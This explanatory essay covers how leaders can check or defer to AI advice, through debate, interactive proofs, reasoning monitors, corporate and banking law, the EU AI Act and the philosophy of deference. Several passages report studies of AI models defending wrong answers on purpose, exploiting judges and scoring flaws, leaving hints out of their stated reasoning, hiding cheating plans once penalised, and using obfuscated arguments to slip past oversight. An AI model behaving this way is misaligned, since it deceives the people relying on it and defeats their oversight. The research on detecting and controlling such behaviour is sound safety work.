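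In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers. The opponent of the rescue might say that only one other bank would fail. The supporter replies that the other two have lent the failing bank more than they can afford to lose, and the opponent answers that they insured those loans. An official can then check whether the insurance contracts exist. Debate relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

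Decomposition splits the question into parts that people can check. Officials could ask separately what the state would pay, what it would recover by selling the bank later, which other banks would fail and what those failures would cost. A different person could check each part, though they might all miss a mistake in how the parts fit together. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

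### Experiments with a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human advisers, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

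The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled advisers would make judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better. In debate, 46% came from the honest side missing an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do less often. However, with GPT-4 as the adviser, debate did no better than consultancy.

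Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with AI advisers and got a clearer result. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% when two advisers debated. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with a debate and less accurate with a single adviser. So a minister has especially good reason to have a second adviser argue the other side when the first is very persuasive.

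*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the single adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the results were mixed. Much of debate's benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than from helping them weigh arguments.

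These tests are very different from strategic advice. In the tests, the story contained the answer, the quotations were certain to be genuine, and one of the two answers was right. No document records what will happen if the minister lets the bank fail. Both advisers could be wrong, or the best choice could be one that neither defends, such as selling the bank to a competitor. A debate could still settle whether the insurance contracts exist, but not how frightened depositors will behave.

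### Experiments without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, one true and one false. Judges were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

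The improvement is encouraging, but the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, which is too few to show that 58% is better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help. A cabinet could copy the voting method by having each minister read the debate and record a verdict before anyone discusses it.

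The results for AI judges are less encouraging for a country that wants to use its own weaker models this way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong AI attempted programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic assessed whether each solution was right, and a weaker AI judged the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge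 tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a minister might get most of the benefit of a debate by asking for one independent critique and having officials check it. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

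The evidence is mixed on whether truth gives an adviser an advantage. Khan and colleagues found that advisers were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their skill. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which instead tested conversations with a single AI, found that arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people unsure of their own answer. False claims did relatively worse with people already confident of the truth. Leaders mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, so they can't count on a false argument sounding weaker.

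AI companies could also use debate to train more honest advisers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. In another study, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

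### Giving people the cases they judge best

The experiments on human review found that adding a person usually makes the results worse when the AI is better at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided this by giving people only the cases in which the AI was unsure. They had an AI and a large group of people check whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the people's majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

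The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw the evidence the AI found but not its verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. A minister could apply this by asking for an adviser's sources before its conclusion. However, as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

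Having people check just the claims an AI is unsure about works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. An adviser trying to steer a minister's decision could express high confidence in its false claims, and no person would check them.

### Checks that work even if the adviser lies

In interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a person who sometimes makes mistakes and can't see how the AI works. The claim under review is definitely true or false and doesn't change during the review. The person repeatedly asks the AI for a detail and checks it, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails.

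The method has these conditions, which must hold however the conversation has gone so far:

1. If the claim is false, a correctly performed check passes it with probability at most q, whatever the AI answers.
2. The person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the AI answers.
3. If the claim is true, the AI's answer is adequate and the person checks it correctly, the check always passes.
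4. If the claim is true, an honest AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least a.
5. The person has time for enough checks to reach the standard of evidence chosen in advance.

Under the first two conditions, a false claim passes each check with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

If q and c are the same for every check, a false claim passes n checks with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. The person chooses δ, the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, and accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks that $\bar{q}^{\,n} \le \delta$. This limits the risk even if the AI is dishonest and has unlimited ability. Under the other conditions, the person accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least $(ac)^n$.

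Suppose the adviser claims that property backs each of the failing bank's 100 largest loans. An official repeatedly picks a loan at random, asks the adviser for the record and compares it with the land registry. The official accepts the claim only after 29 passes in a row. If at least ten loans lack this backing, a correct check passes at most 90% of the time. If the official also performs 99% of checks correctly, the risk of accepting the false claim is below 5%. If the claim is true and the adviser always supplies the right record, the official will accept it at least 74% of the time.

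If only one loan is bad, the official would need about 300 passes to reach the same standard, and looking up all 100 loans would be quicker.

Several small checks can sometimes be safer than one thorough check. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, which uses assumed error rates, a person checks an AI's multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Someone who redoes the whole calculation might accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time because of slips. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong answer at least half the time when done correctly, reduce this to 3.3%, but the person would also reject slightly more right answers.

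The minister could use such checks for the loans, but no registry shows how much the economy would lose if the bank failed. The method does not cover contested judgements or questions for which the evidence is unavailable. Nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the checks reliably enough.

A judge that works well on one set of questions can be useless on a harder set. In simulations with less formal questioning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that its judge was a smaller model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test in which Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones.

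### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest adviser could defeat both debate and decomposition with an argument that is wrong somewhere but so long that nobody can find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer.

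A dishonest debater claims a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but can't tell which. If it challenges one at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

Similarly, an adviser might support its claim that the bank is sound with 10,000 loan valuations, a few of them badly inflated. Its opponent could have good reason to think the total is too high but be unable to name a single bad loan. This problem arose in early debate experiments.

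Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a kind of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, gives its answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.
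5. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it was wrong. Larger errors count for more.

Suppose one of the prover's 100 claims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point. The prover gains almost nothing from so small an error, so it can no longer win with an argument that has a hidden flaw.

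Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win too, but only under two further assumptions: it can answer all the smaller claims correctly, and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

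Suppose an adviser argues that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. This argument is stable with ρ = 4, so a 5% doubt about each study leads to at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 claims all to be true is much more fragile. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. This kind of debate may reject such an argument even when it is correct.

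The case for rescuing a bank could easily be fragile, because the rescue may pay off only if other banks would otherwise fail, a buyer comes forward and parliament approves the money. A minister who used this method would lose some good advice in return for protection against bad advice.

The proof also treats the human's final judgement as correct. It concerns averages over many questions, so it can't guarantee the answer about one bank. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

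### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help a judge who can't assess the answer itself, but the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

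Anthropic researchers found the same problem in 2025 when they put hints about the answers into questions for models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about 25% of the time. An AI adviser might likewise recommend a bank rescue because the minister seems to favour one, then justify it at length by the need to protect depositors without mentioning the minister's opinion.

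Written reasoning can still expose some misconduct. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers used one model to read the reasoning of another that was cheating on programming tasks. The cheating model often stated its plan openly. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A leader should ask whether the company has trained its model's reasoning to look good. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may behave differently.

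Interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model instead of its words, have helped researchers detect planted backdoors and hidden objectives. It is harder to show that they can detect lies about questions nobody can answer. Paul Christiano and colleagues described the difficulty in 2021. Suppose researchers train a lie detector on questions with known answers. It might learn to find the activity that means "a person would believe this" instead of the activity that means "this is true". The two would match on every question that people can answer correctly, so testing the detector on those questions would not reveal the mistake. They would differ when the AI has information that people lack, which is when a minister most needs the detector.

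The minister could still use such a detector as an alarm. If it signals that the adviser is lying about the bank's loans, officials can examine the loans. But the minister learns very little if the detector raises no alarm while the adviser predicts what will happen after the bank fails.

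## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice?

Even after all these checks, a minister could follow an AI's advice to let a bank fail and turn out to be wrong. Nobody can sue an AI or vote it out of office, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the decision. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about refunds. In 2024 the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

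It is less clear what a leader must have done beforehand to escape blame for relying on AI advice that proves wrong. Company law has the most detailed answer.

### What directors must know before they decide

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the American company Trans Union, proposed selling it for $55 a share. He spoke to the board for about 20 minutes. The directors had no study of what the company was worth and had not read the merger agreement, but they approved the sale within about two hours. The shares had been trading at about $38, so the price may well have been good, but in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before deciding.

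Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, also protects directors who take advice. Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they reasonably rely in good faith on experts (Uebler, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, 2020). *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) lists three conditions: directors must believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, and the directors must rely on the advice in good faith. Trans Union's directors claimed this protection and lost, partly because Van Gorkom, the chief executive, did not know the essential terms of the agreement he presented to them.

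### Can an AI be an expert in the eyes of the law?

The simplest argument that section 141(e) does not protect directors who rely on an AI's report is its wording. It covers reports from a company's officers, employees and board committees, and from any "other person" with expert competence. An AI is neither an individual nor a company, so it is arguably not a "person". California's law also lists the persons on whom directors may rely, and an article on JD Supra raises the question of whether it would protect a director who relied on an AI's report. The restriction to persons also has a purpose, because shareholders can question a human expert under oath and sometimes sue one, and a professional body can take away an accountant's licence.

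But lawmakers also wanted directors to seek good information. If an AI values companies more accurately than any investment bank, a rule that protects only directors who ask a bank would push boards towards worse advice. A company could also test an AI on hundreds of past valuations, which would make it easier to show that it chose the AI with care than it would be for most consultants. Those tests would be little evidence of the AI's competence in other matters, such as whether a merger is legal.

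A board can partly avoid the problem by having its finance director use the AI and present the result, since the law protects directors who rely on officers' reports. This works less well if the directors know that the finance director passed on the AI's analysis without being able to judge it. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors need not understand the inner workings of a machine-learning model, but that Delaware law does not protect "blind reliance". On that view, a board could rely on an AI whose reasoning it can't follow if it has made a real effort to test and supervise the AI.

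Courts have settled little about who answers for decisions made on AI advice. By May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders will find such a claim hard to win. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness alone, so plaintiffs usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith. Skadden (2026) notes that a decision that looks mistaken in hindsight does not by itself prove bad faith.

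Australian law is stricter about advice that directors can't check. It presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. In the Centro case of 2011, the Federal Court found that directors had breached their duties by approving accounts that left about A$1.5 billion of debt out of the short-term liabilities, although managers had prepared the accounts and auditors had checked them. A court might accept that a director had assessed an AI's advice by studying the AI's test results, but a director who had neither assessed the advice nor studied the results would have a weak defence. The Australian regulator ASIC reviewed 23 financial firms in 2024 and warned that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls.

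### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have relied for decades on mathematical models that their directors can't follow. American regulators expect banks to subject those models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes this as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to stay objective, and the standing in the bank to get it changed.

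Banking regulators' current guidance on model risk management, issued on 17 April 2026, replaced a well-known letter of 2011. It is weaker than many accounts of effective challenge suggest. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

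The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents on 4 November. It creates no new requirements. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider how serious and reversible a decision is, and whether the people overseeing an AI have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. Under the framework, testing a system once may not be enough, because its maker can update it later.

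National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* cites the OCC's example of a simple agent that can make payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. That makes sense for payments, but it could lead a board to underestimate the risk of AI that only gives advice. A model that drafts a paper recommending a merger cannot carry out the merger, but bad advice could cost the bank far more than a faulty payment.

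No bank will find people expert enough to challenge a superhuman adviser's reasoning. Outside firms that sell models to banks often keep their code and data secret, and for these models the guidance offers a partial substitute for expert challenge. Banks can compare the models' forecasts with what happened. This works for loan losses, where a bank sees thousands of results a year, but not for a one-off decision such as a merger.

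### Europe's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Makers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. This is a modest requirement, given how often people in experiments followed wrong advice they were free to reject. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

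Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed it. It will now apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts, but not advice to ministers. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives an AI that drafts rulings in small claims cases as one example. So the Act will regulate an AI that helps a judge decide a small claim more strictly than one that advises a prime minister to close every school. An adviser built for a listed purpose, such as assessing asylum claims, would be covered even if an official made the final decision. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively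 for military, defence or national security purposes, as the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows.

Lawmakers may have had a good reason to leave ministers out. The Act protects individuals from harm to their health, safety and rights, and if an AI wrongly rejects someone's loan application, that person may have no other defence. Parliaments and voters can hold a minister to account, but they can do so properly only if they know what the minister asked the AI and what it answered.

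### An AI briefing against the intelligence standards

American intelligence agencies have written rules for analysis that its readers often can't check. Congress ordered common standards after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, sets nine standards of analytic tradecraft. Suppose an AI briefs a president on whether a country will invade its neighbour within three months:

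| Standard | How the AI's briefing would do |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | The AI can list them in seconds, but staff must check that they exist and support the claims. |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The AI can give a probability. Only its record on similar questions can show whether to believe it. |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | The AI can label every sentence, but may leave out an assumption that influenced it. |
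| Analyse alternatives | The AI can offer as many as the president wants, though it may make a weak case for them. |
| Address the reader's needs and the implications | The AI can do this well if it knows what the president is considering. |
| Argue clearly and logically | The AI will usually pass, even when it is wrong. |
| Explain any change from earlier judgements | The AI may have no access to last month's briefing, or a new model may have replaced it. |
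| Make accurate judgements | The president will know in three months. |
| Use visual information where it helps | The AI can draw maps and charts, which staff can compare with the data. |

The directive's second standard ties words to numbers, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. A staff member could require an AI to use the same scale and then score it. The seventh standard is valuable for AI because an AI's unexplained reversal may mean only that someone worded the question differently.

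An AI could satisfy most of these standards and still give bad advice, because many of them concern how analysts present a judgement. They are still worth enforcing. An intelligence report that relied on a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) adds that the cargo was supposedly parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that officers were preparing to intercept the ship. Tracing the claim to its source might have stopped it much earlier.

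The directive applies to the agencies' analysts, so a president bypasses it by asking a chatbot directly. The published account of Grok's answer about Venezuela mentions no sources, probabilities or alternatives.

### Buying neutral and truthful models

The US government sets standards for the language models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be neutral, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts and to obtain basic documents about how each model works and how to use it.

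The requirement that a model's answers indicate uncertainty would help any leader. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and another administration might choose a different one. The principle also does little about commercial bias, because a model could favour its maker in advice on regulation without taking any party's side. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, where bad advice could do the most damage.

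Enforcement is uncertain too. In February 2026, more than 30 civic groups told the budget office that Grok's record of false and antisemitic answers was incompatible with the government's requirements, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Several departments still use Grok.

### The request for the president's chatbot records

On 28 October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about his reported conversation with Grok. They asked the White House to preserve everything he and his staff had typed into chatbots for official purposes, along with the answers. They also asked for a private briefing by 11 November on questions such as whether AI companies can read these conversations or train models on them, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*.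 As members of the minority party, they could not compel the White House to respond.

They base their case on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Watergate. It makes a president's official records public property and requires the president to document official decisions and deliberations adequately. A question to a chatbot about capturing a foreign leader seems to fit that description easily. But the Act would not make the conversation public soon. Macagnone explains in *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* that a president can classify some files as personal and delay the release of others after leaving office.

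The Act's future is in doubt. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that it was unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply. Judge John Bates disagreed in May and ordered White House staff to follow it. He found a substantial risk that the government was failing to keep some records, including those on personal devices or created by the president himself, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. But his order does not bind Trump personally, so it is weakest for the records Raskin and Garcia want, a president's own conversations with a chatbot. An appeals court heard the case on 16 October, and its judges pressed the government hard, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026).

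A White House official said the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). This assurance is limited because the administration disputes what the law requires.

The Justice Department also argues that the Act discourages candid advice. Human aides may hold back if they expect historians to read their memos. The argument applies less to a chatbot's answers, since a chatbot has no career to protect, than to the president's questions. A leader who fears looking ignorant may ask fewer questions or use a private phone. Delayed release is a reasonable compromise, because investigators can't reconstruct a lost conversation by asking the chatbot again. It may answer differently, or the company may have retired the model.

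### Cover for good decisions and bad ones

Leaders sometimes avoid sound decisions because they would take the blame if things went wrong. Carl Shulman hopes that trustworthy AI advice will help, because a politician could point to it when defending a sound but risky choice.

Suppose a health minister can order a vaccine before trials finish. There is a 40% chance that it works, and if it does, the benefit is five times the cost. On average, the order returns twice its cost. But if the minister cares equally about credit for success and blame for failure, the 60% chance of blame outweighs the 40% chance of credit, and the minister won't order the vaccine. If following an AI's advice halves the blame, the 60% chance of blame counts only as much as a 30% chance did before. That is less than the 40% chance of credit, so the minister orders the vaccine.

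The same cover would also encourage a bad decision. If success brought benefits worth only 1.5 times the cost, the order would return 60% of its cost on average. The minister's chances of credit and blame would be unchanged, so the minister would still go ahead. AI advice improves decisions in this way only if the public gives more cover to leaders who had good reason to trust it.

Blame can also fall on someone with little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with a few minutes to approve a long list of targets could be held responsible for an error in a database that someone else maintained. If the military can blame the software and its maker can blame the data, as in the dispute over the Minab strike, nobody has a strong reason to fix the problem.

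Leaders can also try to avoid blame for a doubtful plan by asking several AIs and citing only one that endorses it. Suppose each of five AIs has a 30% chance of endorsing the plan. If their answers are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will endorse it. Shared errors would lower that figure, but a leader can also reword the question until one AI agrees. A complete record of the questions would reveal this, but a record of only the cited answer would not.

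## When is it reasonable to follow advice one cannot check?

A minister who has asked an AI adviser a question and recorded the answer still has to decide whether to follow it. Philosophers were debating how far to defer to someone who knows more long before AI advisers existed, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

### Letting the adviser's answer replace one's own

Pre-emption is the view that an authority's opinion should replace a person's own reasons on a question, not just count alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it for laws and orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. For example, a driver who obeys traffic lights will crash less often than one who judges every junction afresh.

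*Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) explains that Linda Zagzebski extended this from actions to beliefs. On her account, if I conscientiously judge that I will do better by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my other reasons. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* allows the authority to be an object as well as a person, so an AI could qualify.

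The main argument for pre-emption rests on the adviser's track record:

1. On questions of this kind, the adviser is right more often than the leader.
2. The leader can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong.
3. So when they disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right, and a leader who overrules it will usually swap a right answer for a wrong one.
4. The leader will therefore be right most often by adopting the adviser's answer every time.

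Suppose the leader is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the adviser on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. A leader who kept their own answer in a random half of the disagreements would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if they always followed the adviser.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a different argument. An expert has probably already considered whatever a layperson knows about the subject, so a layperson who adds those reasons to the expert's verdict counts them twice. Grundmann limits this to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that they know something relevant that the expert doesn't, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers.

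Grundmann expects these conditions to hold in most meetings between laypeople and experts. They probably hold when a governor reads a forecast of a hurricane's path, but they often fail when a prime minister asks whether to sign a treaty. The prime minister may know of a private promise to an ally, the recommendation will depend partly on values, and well-informed people can reasonably disagree about the rest.

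Critics of pre-emption often cite a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that the patient can't use their own medical opinions to decide this if the doctor's authority has already replaced them. The patient needs a reason from outside medicine, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing that many pills in an hour.

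Grundmann also warns against rejecting advice just because it sounds absurd. If someone tied a rope tightly round the equator and then added 12 metres to it, the rope could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. That height is 12 divided by 2π, yet most people find the result incredible. A superhuman adviser would presumably say many true things that sound equally wrong, so a leader who vetoed everything that sounded absurd would reject some of the adviser's best advice.

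An expert who exploits people's trust is a harder problem for pre-emption. Lackey (2021) raises this objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, and Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption against such objections in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. The objection matters a great deal for AI because the track-record argument assumes that the adviser's mistakes are honest. If the adviser is deliberately steering the leader, the reasons the leader has set aside may include the only evidence of it.

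### Weighing the adviser's answer with other reasons

Lange argues that users should treat an AI's answer as a weighty reason to add to their own, a position philosophers call the total-evidence view. He thinks pre-emption, in which the answer replaces the user's own reasons, is especially risky with AI, because people who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already accounted for everything they know.

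In Lange's version, the user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise the user defers and gives their own opinion no weight, which makes this version closer to pre-emption than its name suggests.

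Lange claims that this approach has three advantages. It helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for problems. It justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as the usual moral grounds. And it explains why distrusting an AI is sometimes reasonable and not just fear of new technology. The claim about skills seems the weakest, because a minister who looks for problems in an AI's forecast gets little practice at forecasting.

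The obvious objection is that a much weaker judge who adds an opinion makes the result worse, as people did in many of the experiments on human review. Suppose an adviser's forecasts of deaths in an epidemic typically miss by 10,000 and a minister's by 30,000, and their errors are independent. If the minister averages the two forecasts, the typical miss rises to about 16,000. Giving the minister's forecast a weight of 10% would reduce the typical miss slightly, from 10,000 to about 9,500, but any weight above 20% makes the combined forecast worse than the adviser's alone. If the minister has the same information as the adviser and simply makes more mistakes with it, the best weight is zero.

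So a leader should contribute facts rather than hunches. For example, a minister who knows that the army is about to open three field hospitals should tell the adviser and ask again, as Lange also recommends. If the minister merely feels that the forecast is too high, they should probably not change it.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems deserve this kind of deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close to meeting these conditions.

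### Who has the right to choose

Both views are about getting the right answer. According to the legitimacy argument, accountable people should make some choices even when an AI would choose better. A minister's decision binds people who never agreed to it. The minister's right to bind them comes from an election or a lawful appointment, and from those people's power to remove the minister later, so an AI does not have that right, however accurate it is.

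Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, makes a general version of this objection to Raz. He argues that the benefit I would get from obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason to think they have authority over me. For example, a neighbour who is brilliant with money has no right to run my savings. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that Raz's account can't explain where democratic authority comes from.

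A minister can still believe an AI without obeying it. In McMyler's example, someone who copies a skilled neighbour's gardening isn't obeying her. Keren (2014) also separates belief from obedience in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, arguing that an authority's view can replace one's own reasons for a belief, but that Raz's test for political authority doesn't carry over to belief. A minister can therefore accept an AI's estimate that closing schools will prevent 2,000 deaths, but must still decide how much lost schooling that is worth.

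Defenders of the legitimacy argument should acknowledge that keeping a minister in charge can lead to worse results. If an AI's choices would save 1,000 more lives a year than the minister's, then 1,000 more people die each year with the minister in charge. Parliaments already give up some control for better results, for example by letting central banks set interest rates, but they can take that power back. The legitimacy argument therefore seems strongest for decisions that voters couldn't correct afterwards, such as changing the electoral system or starting a war, and weak for decisions such as how much water to keep in a reservoir.

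Raz also requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Leaders can meet the condition for hurricane forecasts, but probably not for one-off strategic advice.

### How trusted advice might have changed 2020

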